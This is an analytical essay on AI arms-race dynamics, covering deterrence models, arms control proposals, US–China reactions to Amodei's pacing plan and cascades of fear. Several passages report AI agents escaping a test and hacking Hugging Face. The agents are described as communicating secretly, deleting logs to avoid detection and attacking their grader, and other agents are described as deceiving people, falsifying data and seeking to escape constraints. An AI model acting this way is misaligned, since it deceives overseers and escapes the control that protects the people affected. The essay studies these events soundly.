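He expects the same pressure to cause crises between states. One possibility is a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that fighting escalates before people can step in. He also doubts that the Cold War is a reassuring precedent. The superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and habits of talking to each other, whereas AI could change the balance within weeks or months.

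Later events give Brundage some support. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a secure test and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But Bensinger also reports that OpenAI paused some model development the next month, partly to make sure it could monitor its models. Competition evidently does not always outweigh caution, and we cannot tell from a single incident how much of the problem was due to haste.

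Most of the benefit that Kreps describes comes from visibility. Speed helps only by shortening the ambiguous period, and a higher annual risk can easily cancel that gain. Suppose the period would last ten years, with a 4% chance of a disastrous miscalculation each year, for a total risk of about a third. If racing cut the period to five years but raised the annual risk to 8%, the total would be about the same. Speed also makes a rival harder to watch, because each estimate of its capabilities goes out of date sooner.

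Kreps's assumptions also fit 2026 poorly. She puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away, which looks far too long now that AI is speeding up AI research. She also assumes that governments and rival companies can follow progress through published tests, computing use and disclosures about models, but the strongest models are unreleased. She admits that a state that opens up alone may lose ground, and fierce competition heightens that risk. Her case for clarity is therefore stronger than her case for speed.

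### When a weak state gains by hiding

More clarity can also be harmful, because a state that opens itself to inspection may reveal that it is defenceless. Saddam Hussein had no weapons of mass destruction by the late 1990s, but he refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model this "deterrence by doubt" and find that it can reduce the spread of weapons.

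In their model, a big power, A, faces a small power, B, which has no advanced weapons but can try to acquire them. B can also admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. B does not know whether A's leader is a dove, who never attacks, a hawk, who always attacks, or an opportunist. An opportunist who thinks B is unarmed will attack, but one who is sure that B is armed and not unusually dangerous will hold back.

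A simplified example shows why hiding capabilities can replace arming. Suppose B would lose 100 in an attack if unarmed and 20 if armed. A weapons programme costs 22 and has an even chance of working. If A can see what B has, an unarmed B faces a 70% chance of attack and an armed B a 10% chance.

- Without a programme, B expects to lose 70.
- With one, it expects to lose 22 for the programme, plus an average of 36 from attacks, or 58 in all. It therefore tries to arm.

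Now suppose that A cannot see what B has, and that its doubts keep the chance of attack at 50% whatever B does.

- Without a programme, B expects to lose 50.
- With one, it expects to lose 22 plus an average of 30, or 52. It therefore does better not to arm.

A hidden weapon helps B only if A attacks, while a visible one may also prevent the attack. Secrecy therefore gives B less reason to arm, and in this example it also leaves B better off. But A's doubt is reasonable only if there is some chance that B arms in secret. If A knew that B never did, it would treat B as unarmed.

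The result depends on three conditions. B must be willing to arm if A can see what weapons it has, and secrecy must make B much less likely to arm. If weapons are so expensive that B would stay unarmed even without secrecy, A gains nothing from the ambiguity. A must also fear that B might be the kind of state that would share its weapons with terrorists. Without that fear, an armed B would show its weapons, and A would conclude that any state that refused inspection was unarmed.

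Even when ambiguity helps A, it can hurt B, because some opportunists will guess wrong and attack B when it is armed. The model probably fits a small country that fears a great power's cyberattacks better than it fits the United States and China. A country already near the frontier has many reasons to build strong AI besides deterrence, so secrecy would restrain it less. Doubt about its progress could also alarm a rival rather than deter it.

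### When knowing a rival's strength raises the risk

Knowing a rival's strength can also lead a state to take less care with its own technology. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a model of teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random ability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety finishes first. If its safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

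A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At the maximum enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The table shows the resulting risk of disaster with two teams.

| | No team knows any team's ability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
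| **Ability matters a lot, enmity is high** (*µ* = 3, *e* = 1) | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| **Ability matters little, enmity is moderate** (*µ* = 0.5, *e* = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When each team knows both teams' abilities, the danger comes from close races. If the leader took too much care, the other team would cut its own safety and overtake it. The leader's safety level can therefore be no higher than its lead divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, a team with a lead of 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 or more can be completely safe.

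When each team knows only its own ability, weak teams take the largest risks, but a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When teams know each other's abilities, the largest risks come from closely matched teams. If abilities vary widely, two closely matched teams are much more common than two weak ones, so the race is safer when teams don't know each other's abilities. Shared knowledge is safer if abilities vary little and enmity is below its maximum. With enmity at 0.5, the model's formulas make shared knowledge more dangerous only when *µ*, which measures how widely abilities vary, is above about 1.67.

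In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead give each state a probability of winning that depends on its lead and on how decisive the race is. A state with a lead of *d* in a race with decisiveness *m* wins with probability 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*md*</sup>), where e is about 2.718. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1 and 77% of the time if *m* is 6.

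They find that mutual knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive and abilities vary enough relative to the level of enmity. In the case they plot, mutual knowledge becomes riskier at *m* = 6. When luck matters more, states gain little by sacrificing safety, and those that learn their abilities are far apart compete less. States that don't know their own ability are at least as safe as those that know it privately, but no government can rely on its AI companies to remain unaware of their abilities.

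Their historical examples fit the model but are a weak test of it. When the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States learned that it was close behind and sped up its own programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. But the two cases differed in many other ways, above all because the superpowers were already rivals and South Africa was not competing with either of them.

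The current AI race is hard to place in this model. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the route to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists still published their findings openly. By 1942 the United States could forecast its progress, and it invested far more in speed. AI developers now have a fairly clear method, which suggests small leads could matter a lot. But small leads are less decisive when rivals can steal or copy advances, as they can in AI, and Brundage thinks other states will not be far behind by default.

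The models may also be too optimistic about how states will act when they learn they are behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested people in a race where unsafe choices were faster but riskier. Their choices depended more on their position in the race than on the level of risk, and falling behind led them to choose less safely. If governments behave the same way, a large, visible gap between them may not make the race safer.

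States may show more restraint if they are unsure whether anyone can build superintelligence. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), moderate uncertainty about this makes a mutual pause rational in more cases, because each state is less confident that a sprint would succeed.

However, not knowing what a rival is doing has a different effect from not knowing what it can do. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms that fear disaster enough to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they cannot reliably tell whether the others have stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each holds out for the others to quit. Rivals in that position may be better off knowing whether the other side is still training larger models, even if they are safer not knowing exactly how good those models are.

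## Ambiguity about what a state intends, and about what its AI does unasked

Even a government that knew exactly how good a rival's AI was would face intention ambiguity, which is uncertainty about what the state that deploys an AI system means to do with it. It would have to answer three questions:

- What does the rival want now?
- What would the rival want if AI gave it overwhelming power?
- If the rival's AI does something hostile, did anyone order it to?

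### Why arms control struggles with AI

A state can show that it is peaceful more easily when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. Similarly, it could show that its AI was for hospitals and factories if civilian AI looked different from military AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the two look alike, and that AI is therefore in a "dead zone" for arms control.

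Civilian and military AI are nearly impossible to tell apart, and both are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces. Nuclear technology also has civilian and military uses, but it is confined to a few areas. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power plant without learning much about the host's tanks or aircraft, which is one reason states have accepted inspections.

If the United States and China agreed not to use AI to plan cyberattacks, inspectors would need to see how each side trained its models and what its armed forces asked them to do. This is because a model that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for hackers to exploit. But those records would also reveal trade secrets and military weaknesses, so both governments would refuse to share them, and neither would know whether the other was complying. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject proposals for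 an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, at least for general-purpose models.

Vaynman and Volpe also expect AI to make some familiar weapons harder to recognise. Warships look different from cargo ships partly because they need room for a large crew. A navy could fit missiles to a self-steering cargo ship, which might still look like any other freighter. Armies quickly turned commercial drones into weapons in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, and Vaynman and Volpe think AI could cut the time such conversions take from months to hours.

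Their argument is strongest against agreements that forbid military uses and allow civilian ones. A cap on the computing power used to train any model would cover both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart, but they would still have to distinguish training from everyday use. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes.

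### A cartel to keep military AI recognisable

Vaynman and Volpe propose that the leading states and companies deliberately make military AI look different from civilian AI. They cite rockets as a precedent. In the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union deployed nuclear missiles and space launchers in much the same way. By the 1970s, they had put the missiles in hardened underground silos so they could survive an attack, while the space launchers stayed above ground and used liquid fuel. Military and civilian rockets became easy to tell apart because planners had different priorities for each.

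For AI, the leading states and companies would form a cartel with common rules. Members would mark military systems with cryptographic watermarks, run them on special chips or isolated networks, and build them so people could follow their reasoning. They would audit one another and share military AI only with countries that followed the rules. The model is the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports and restrict sales to outsiders.

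Companies might join the cartel for commercial reasons. American chemical firms accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because they stood to lose up to $600 million a year if governments shut them out of regulated markets. AI companies could face similar pressure, since governments are large customers and can refuse to buy from firms outside the cartel.

Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that members of a cartel would be tempted to cheat. They think a cartel can work only if a cheater can neither keep a secret advantage for long nor gain much from it. They assume the leading states will reach each milestone at about the same time. If AI that speeds up AI research can turn a short lead into a long one, this assumption fails, and the cartel would be weakest in the situation governments fear most.

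The lack of a watermark also doesn't prove that a system is civilian, because a government could secretly use an ordinary commercial model for military purposes. Catching this would require audits, which would again risk exposing secrets. The proposal therefore works better for missiles and drones, which armies have to deploy where others can see them, than for cyberattacks or weapons research, which rely mainly on the general-purpose model. Countries outside the cartel might also see the proposal as a way of keeping them behind.

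### When a company's work looks like the state's

AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the best human players of the board game Go. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xiao of how Chinese military researchers interpreted AlphaGo. These military researchers consistently connected DeepMind's abilities with the power of the American state, and treated private firms' capabilities as an extension of the government's.

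This view is partly right. Patell and Guest note that the US military has awarded AI contracts with a ceiling of $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that the government could buy powerful capabilities from companies that remain independent. But they warn that rivals may believe the ties are closer than they are. A Chinese analyst who makes this mistake will count every impressive American product as a gain for the Pentagon, even if the Pentagon has no access to the product or plans for it.

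American companies encourage this reading when they describe their work as part of a contest between political systems. In an essay on the United States and China in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and credits their companies with building "the tools for AI dominance". Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen, drew the natural conclusion when he told the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people describe AI as the technology that decides national security.

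### Caution or containment?

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers that nobody had told them to attack. He did not ask companies to stop training models. His plan had three steps:

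1. Each leading company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them.

The same essay called for Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* quotes Amodei as wanting to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible", so that democracies would have room to slow down.

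Amodei's reasoning is coherent if one shares his fears. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains that he thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If American companies are six months ahead, they can spend six months on safety before Chinese companies overtake them. He also expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are trying to avoid. In his view, the chip controls allow American companies to be cautious without being overtaken.

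To a Chinese official, the same plan could look like a way for the United States to stay ahead at less risk. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow the Americans closely. They learn partly from newly released American models, so if American companies held each model back for another six months of safety tests, Chinese companies would have older models to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead and might widen it. Amodei himself said that one benefit of coordinated pacing was that it would not sacrifice the American lead.

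Beijing reacted within two days. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", and a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt the global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry called it "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, writes that the ministry treated a personal blog post as though it were White House policy. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly seeking to widen the lead over it.

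The White House had rejected the main proposal. President Trump played down calls to slow AI the day after the essay appeared. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The next day he called the warnings about AI a "sick conspiracy" that pleased only China. The essay was therefore no evidence of American policy on slowing down, and the Commerce Ministry was wrong to treat it as policy. But the ministry was largely right about the aim Beijing objected to, since Amodei and Trump agreed that the United States should stay ahead.

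That aim still does not settle what kind of state China faces, because a frightened America and a domineering one would both want to stay ahead. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 60% chance that the United States seeks dominance and a 40% chance that it seeks only safety. They expect an America that seeks dominance to support "slow down, but keep China behind" with a probability of 90%, and one that seeks only safety to support it with a probability of 70%. If they see such support, their estimate that America seeks dominance becomes

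(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.7) = 66%.

A proposal that its author meant as caution has made them slightly more suspicious, even though they reasoned correctly.

They would learn much more from an offer of equal limits on both countries, because a United States seeking dominance would be much less likely to make one. But such an offer would also leave the United States more exposed if China cheated. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, quoted by ABC News, describes the same difficulty from Beijing's side, asking what cooperation would consist of if Washington wants help with safety while restricting China's access to computing power.

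Beijing's public replies are weak evidence of what its leaders believe. Chinese officials have good reason to portray chip controls as aggression whether or not they believe it, and they lose nothing by it. The study of how military researchers saw AlphaGo is probably better evidence that Chinese analysts do not distinguish American companies from the American state, although those researchers do not make policy.

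The United States has the same trouble judging what China intends. Xi Jinping has warned of losing control of AI, and in July 2026 China launched an international organisation to promote AI governance, with 29 founding members. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that some observers saw the organisation as a response to an American-led group that coordinates AI supply chains. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said China had already rejected a slowdown and that the United States could neither trust China nor verify its promises. American officials have found evidence that organisations linked to China are trying to copy the best American models. These attempts suggest that China wants similar capabilities, but a country that only feared falling behind would want them too.

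In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for AI legislation and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. Any steps that required the company to give something up are better evidence of its sincerity than an essay, but they are evidence only about Anthropic, not the American government.

### What a winner would want

Even if Chinese leaders were certain that the American government wanted only safety, they would still have to ask what it would want after AI had made it far stronger than any other country. Today it has to consider retaliation, lost trade and the reactions of its allies, but with a decisive strategic advantage it might not have to. In the worst case, which Patell and Guest call "trampling", the United States would use that advantage to threaten another country's survival.

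Past conduct is a poor guide, because no government has ever had that much power. Its aims might also change as its power grew, or under a new president. Official statements offer little reassurance. According to The New Indian Express, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter", and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude the same about an American lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* summarises an earlier essay in which Amodei supported using AI for national defence in every way except those that would make democracies more like their autocratic adversaries. That limit would protect citizens of democracies from their own governments, but it would do much less to restrain what a democracy might do to an autocracy.

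Patell and Guest think the problem is less hopeless than it sounds. A rival may doubt that AI can give anyone such an advantage, that the United States will be the one to get it, or that the United States would use it to trample the rival. If the rival puts each of these at 50%, given that the ones before it are true, the chance of being trampled is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Persuading the rival to lower only the last estimate to 20% would reduce the total to 5%. Whether 5% is low enough depends on what the rival thinks it would risk by acting first.

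### When nobody gave the order

An AI system can also do something hostile that no government or company wanted. The clearest case so far is the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* reports that 700 of OpenAI's agents took part during a test. They found a way to communicate secretly, coordinated the break-in, and edited and deleted their activity logs to avoid detection. OpenAI did not know of their escape until Hugging Face told it. According to Amodei, the agents also sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that was grading them.

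Amodei acknowledges that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. The Los Angeles Times mentions Anthropic agents that set up fake profiles to deceive people. In September, OpenAI disclosed six more cases in which its agents had hidden their actions, falsified data or written instructions meant to free themselves from constraints.

Hugging Face could simply call OpenAI, but if a rival's AI attacked a country's health service or power grid, the government would have to choose among three explanations.

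| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | People made a mistake, such as connecting a test to real computers, and the AI did what they had asked | The developer's records match what the AI did, and the attack ends when the mistake is fixed |
| Misalignment | The AI pursued an aim that nobody had given it | The records show a different task, the targets are of little use to the rival, and the AI attacked its own developer too |
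| Policy | The rival government ordered the attack | The targets and timing suit the government, it uses what the AI stole, and attacks resume by a new route after a complaint |

Misalignment explains the Hugging Face attack well. The targets had nothing to do with the agents' task, and a spy agency would gain little by having agents attack their own grader. But investigators needed OpenAI's records to establish much of this. A foreign government without them would have seen hundreds of coordinated intruders, secret communications and missing logs, and might well have suspected a professional intelligence operation.

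It could not have relied on a denial either. If China had been the victim and had complained to Washington that day, American officials could have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong about what an American system had done. Attribution usually means tracing an attack to particular computers and their owners, which would have led investigators to OpenAI without showing whether anyone there had intended the attack.

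These incidents have also made deleted logs weaker evidence that an attack was ordered. Suppose a victim starts with a 30% estimate that it was, and knows that attackers acting on orders delete their logs 80% of the time. If the alternative is malfunctioning software that deletes its logs 10% of the time, missing logs raise the estimate to 77%. If the alternative is an AI agent that attacks without orders and deletes its logs 60% of the time, missing logs raise the estimate to only 36%. Nobody knows the true rates, but the July attack shows that the rate for AI agents acting without orders is no longer close to zero.

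How sure the victim should be before it retaliates depends on how much harm each possible mistake would do. Let *q* be the probability that the rival ordered the attack, *W* the harm from retaliating against a rival that did not, and *D* the harm from leaving an ordered attack unpunished. The victim should retaliate only if *q* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *D*). If *W* is 60 and *D* is 20, it should be more than 75% sure. In the example above, the victim would have retaliated when missing logs reliably indicated a human order, but should now hold back.

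If the victim wrongly concludes that the rival government ordered the attack, it punishes a government that did not. That government sees an unprovoked attack and may respond in kind, so a software failure could start a spiral of retaliation. Retaliation would not stop the agents, since nobody in the rival government controls them, and it would make that government less willing to help find them.

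If the victim wrongly concludes that the attack was unintended, the attacker keeps what it stole and learns that it can try again. The victim may even send the attacker a technical report on the intrusion, which would reveal how it was detected. Future attackers could also claim that their attacks were unintended. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the defence analyst Karl Mueller notes that threats of retaliation do little to deter a state that expects its attack to stay hidden. He adds that attacks small enough to hide may do less damage. This would be less reassuring if Amodei is right that a swarm might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, because a state could then do enormous damage and blame its AI.

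A developer that mistakes misalignment for an accident might disconnect the test from the internet, declare the problem solved and keep using a model that will look for another way out.

Before deciding whether to retaliate, a victim can cut the agents off, publish what it knows and demand, perhaps through the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, that the rival shut them down and open the developer's records. These steps make sense under all three explanations and do fairly little harm if the victim has guessed wrong. The rival's response also provides some evidence, since a government that never ordered the attack has more reason to open the records than one that did.

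Repeated incidents would make it less important whether a government ordered them. After a first escape, a government can plausibly say it did not know its companies' agents would behave this way. After several, it knows the risk. If it still lets companies run the same kind of agents with the same weak controls, the victims may hold it responsible even though it never gave an order.

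## How a small suspicion spreads into a general race

A government that doubts its rival's intentions also has to consider how the rival sees its own intentions. Suppose two governments are each 95% sure that the other would rather not race. Each knows that the other has a small doubt and may race to be safe. This gives each a further reason to race, and each knows that the other has it too. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling illustrated this chain of fears with a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

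Among states, this reasoning can make arming cascade from a few that would arm anyway to many that arm only because they expect others to. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows when such a cascade stops and when it reaches everyone.

### Who arms, and why

In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to arm. For AI, arming could mean starting a crash programme that puts speed ahead of safety. Each state has a private cost of arming, *c*, which covers money, political trouble and anything else its leaders must give up. A state that arms alone gains *m*, and a state that stays unarmed while the other arms loses *d*.

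| | Other arms | Other restrains |
|---|---|---|
| **State arms** | −*c* | *m* − *c* |
| **State restrains** | −*d* | 0 |

If *q* is the chance that the other state arms, arming is worth (1 − *q*)*m* − *c* on average and restraint is worth −*qd*. A state therefore arms when *c* is below

*m* + *q*(*d* − *m*).

A state whose cost of arming is below *m* will arm regardless of what it expects the other to do. A state whose cost is between *m* and *d* has the preferences of the trust dilemma, so it wants to match the other's choice.

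As long as *d* is larger than *m*, a higher *q* raises the limit, so states with somewhat higher costs arm too. These states arm only out of fear, but an unarmed rival loses as much to them as to a greedy state. Their arming therefore increases *q*, which raises the limit again and leads states with still higher costs to arm.

Suppose that *c* could lie anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal likelihood, and that *m* is 0.05. There is then a 5% chance that a state would arm regardless. If *d* is 0.55, the cascade runs like this:

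1. States with costs below 0.05 arm whatever happens, so *q* is at least 5%.
2. This raises the limit to 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.075, so *q* is at least 7.5%.
3. The limit rises to 0.0875, and *q* with it.
4. Each round adds half as much as the one before, and arming stops at 10%.

In general, each round is *d* − *m* times the size of the previous one. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) gives a formula for where the process ends, which in this example is *m* / (1 − (*d* − *m*)).

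| Loss from being unarmed (*d*) | New recruits for every 100 that arm | Final chance that a state arms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 50 | 10% |
| 0.75 | 70 | 17% |
| 0.85 | 80 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 90 | 50% |
| 1.00 | 95 | 100% |

A small change in perceived danger matters so much near the bottom of the table because it affects every round. At 0.55 the rounds shrink quickly, and raising *d* by 0.01 adds only 0.2 percentage points to the final figure. But at 0.95 they shrink slowly, and the same change adds more than 5 points.

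When *d* is 1.00, everyone arms, even though there is a 90% chance that neither of the two states is a greedy one that would arm regardless. Making greedy states rarer does not help, because the formula gives 100% for any *m* above zero. When *d* is 0.95, cutting *m* from 0.05 to 0.01 cuts arming from 50% to 17%. The difference comes from the states that would never arm. At 0.95, one state in twenty has a cost above *d* and stays unarmed whatever it fears, while at 1.00 there are no such states. A state with a cost slightly below *d* has a reason to hold back because it might be facing a state that never arms, and its restraint reassures others.

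Thucydides described diplomats who used this kind of reasoning before the Peloponnesian War. As *The Hobbesian Trap* recounts, envoys from Corcyra persuaded Athens to join their local war by arguing that a war with Sparta was coming anyway, while Corinthian envoys urged Sparta to act before Athens grew stronger. Both arguments worked by raising *q* and didn't require anyone to want the war.

### How belief in a decisive advantage feeds the cascade

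The belief that AI can give a decisive strategic advantage mainly raises *d*. A state that expects a rival's lead to be temporary may fear losing some trade or influence if it falls behind. If it expects the lead to be permanent, it may fear for its survival, as in the "trampling" that Patell and Guest describe.

Such an advantage would also raise *m* for a government that wants to dominate others. But *d* rises even for a government that doesn't, so the belief can lead peaceful states to race.

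This belief has influential supporters. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, has argued that whoever leads in AI first will gain compounding advantages that nobody can overcome. The paper argues instead that unrestrained development gives adversaries new vulnerabilities to exploit. If governments accepted this argument, *d* would fall.

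Public statements that the winner takes everything probably do extra harm. A Chinese official who hears one from Washington may come to believe it, which raises China's *d*. Even an official who thinks it is nonsense learns that Americans believe it and are therefore more likely to race, which raises *q*.

Cheaper AI has a similar effect. If *d* is 0.95 and the highest possible cost of arming falls from 1 to 0.95, nobody has a cost above *d* and everyone arms. Commercial demand lowers the cost of a national AI programme, because companies will pay for much of the computing power and research anyway.

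### What can stop a cascade

How far the cascade spreads depends on how costs are distributed. If low costs are rare, a state with a moderate cost has little to fear from states more willing to arm than itself, because there are few of them. Suppose the chance that a state's cost is below *c* is *c*² rather than *c*, and *m* is 0.224, so that 5% of states would still arm whatever they expected others to do. A cascade that starts with them stops at about 8%, even when *d* is 1.00. Universal arming is still possible if everyone expects it, but it is no longer inevitable.

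The cascade also requires that neither state know the other's cost of arming. Baliga and Sjöström show that it need not happen if one side's cost becomes common knowledge. Suppose *d* is 1.00 and everyone learns that B's cost is above about 0.10, as it would be for nine states in ten. B can then refrain from arming if it expects A to arm only in the 5% of cases where A would arm regardless. A, knowing this, can hold back in the other 95%. Revealing one state's cost therefore makes it possible to avoid a race that was otherwise certain. But a high cost is difficult to reveal credibly, because a state with a low cost would also like its rival to think its cost is high.

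### Doubts about the other side's doubts

*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) shows that two states can fail to cooperate even when each is certain that both would return cooperation. In the model, the states are unsure about military technology rather than about each other's costs. If technology favours attack strongly enough, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and otherwise a trust dilemma. Each state has its own estimate of how strongly technology favours attack, which may be slightly wrong.

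Suppose a true value above 0 on some scale means a trust dilemma. Each state has a reading of that value and knows that the other's reading could be up to 1 point higher or lower, with every difference equally likely. A state shows restraint only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the other will.

1. A state with a reading below −1 is certain that it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it races.
2. A state with a reading of −0.8 sees a 40% chance that the other's reading is below −1. It can be at most 60% sure of the other's restraint, so it races too. The same is true of every reading below −2/3.
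3. Since every state below −2/3 races, a state needs a reading of at least −1/3 to restrain.
4. Each further round raises the requirement by another third of a point. It passes 10 after 33 rounds and keeps rising, so no reading is ever high enough.

A state with a reading of 10 is certain that it is in a trust dilemma. It is also certain that the other state is certain of this, and that the other state knows the first is certain. But if it follows the chain of beliefs far enough, it reaches a state that would race, and fear of that state spreads back along the chain. Better intelligence does not break the chain. If the readings could differ by only 0.01, each step would be a hundredth as long, but the steps would still continue without end.

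With readings of this kind, the result holds only if a state needs more than 50% confidence before it will restrain itself. If this trust threshold is below 50%, the requirement falls from round to round and restraint can survive. Katzke and Futerman's two examples, with thresholds of 1/9 and 90%, therefore lead to opposite conclusions.

No cabinet reasons through 33 layers of belief, and Acharya and Ramsay offer the layers as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how others see them. The argument is most convincing for states near the boundary, where only two or three steps separate a state that prefers restraint from one that would race. Governments may well be near that boundary with AI, because nobody knows whether AI will favour the attacker.

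This seems to conflict with *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, where moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a pause easier. But the states in that model share the same uncertainty, so neither has to guess what the other has concluded. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, each state has a private estimate and has to guess the other's, and this guessing leads them to race.

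### Can talking stop it?

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice and binds no one, such as a promise of restraint that no court can enforce. It seems useless against a cascade because every state, even one that plans to arm, wants its rival to hold back. All of them should therefore send the most reassuring message, so rivals can't use it to tell which states plan to arm.

Baliga and Sjöström found a way around this, because states want different things from a conversation. A state that is going to arm anyway mainly wants to keep its rival unarmed. So does a state that finds arming very costly. But a state in the middle cares most about doing whatever its rival does, so it will accept a greater risk that the rival arms in return for knowing what to expect. This makes the following pattern stable:

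| Cost of arming | What the state says | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "Dove" | Arms |
| Middle | "Hawk" | Restrains if the other also said "Hawk", and otherwise arms |
| High | "Dove" | Restrains if the other also said "Dove", and otherwise arms |

If two states both say "Hawk", they can safely hold back, because each has shown that it is not a state that would arm no matter what the other did. Two states that both say "Dove" may still be wrong about each other, but each knows the other is not in the middle group. Fear spreads from low-cost states to high-cost ones through that group, so the cascade stops without it.

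How well this works depends on how rare the most aggressive states are. Suppose costs again range evenly from 0 to 1 and *d* is 1.2, so that without talk both states would certainly arm. Solving Baliga and Sjöström's equations for their most peaceful pattern gives these outcomes:

| Chance that a state would arm regardless | Both restrain | Only one arms | Both arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
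| 1% | 63% | 24% | 12% |
| 0.1% | 85% | 12% | 3% |

Talk can therefore nearly eliminate the race, but only if almost no state is sure to arm. It also creates a danger that did not exist when everyone armed, because a state with low arming costs can pose as a dove and then arm alone. Baliga and Sjöström cite Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35% of the British one without intending to keep the promise. In their model, every state still does better on average with talk than when a race is certain, but that may not reassure a government that fears a decisive AI advantage. The result is also fragile, because an outcome in which both sides ignore what the other says is equally stable.

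Talk by outsiders can make a race more likely. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström add an extremist in country A who wants A to be aggressive and knows how willing its government is to arm. The extremist makes a provocative statement only when A's government is hesitant and fear could push it into arming. B expects this to work and becomes much more likely to arm, so A arms in self-defence. Silence also alarms B, because it may mean that A's government is aggressive enough to arm without being pushed. Both countries would be better off without the extremist, but neither can safely ignore the provocation while it expects the other to respond. An AI company or political faction that wanted a race and had inside knowledge of its own government could do the same.

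Acharya and Ramsay are much more pessimistic about diplomacy. In their model, talk changes nothing if only one state can speak and it has a limited number of messages. If each state can send one of two messages, talk still fails under some conditions, but they could not prove that it always fails.

The proof of the two-message result covers only cases in which each state must be more than 7/8 sure of the other's restraint before it will restrain itself. It does not rule out successful talks when the threshold is two-thirds. But the thresholds that seem most likely in a race for a decisive advantage are high, so the result may apply where diplomacy is most needed.

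The two papers disagree because their states are uncertain about different things. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, each state privately knows its own cost, which reveals nothing about the other's. States with different costs have different reasons for talking, so their messages can carry information. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both states are estimating the same fact. A state whose estimate is just too low for it to hold back has almost the same beliefs as one whose estimate is just high enough, and both want the rival to hold back. The one that plans to race therefore sends the same message as the one that plans to hold back, so the rival can't rely on that message.

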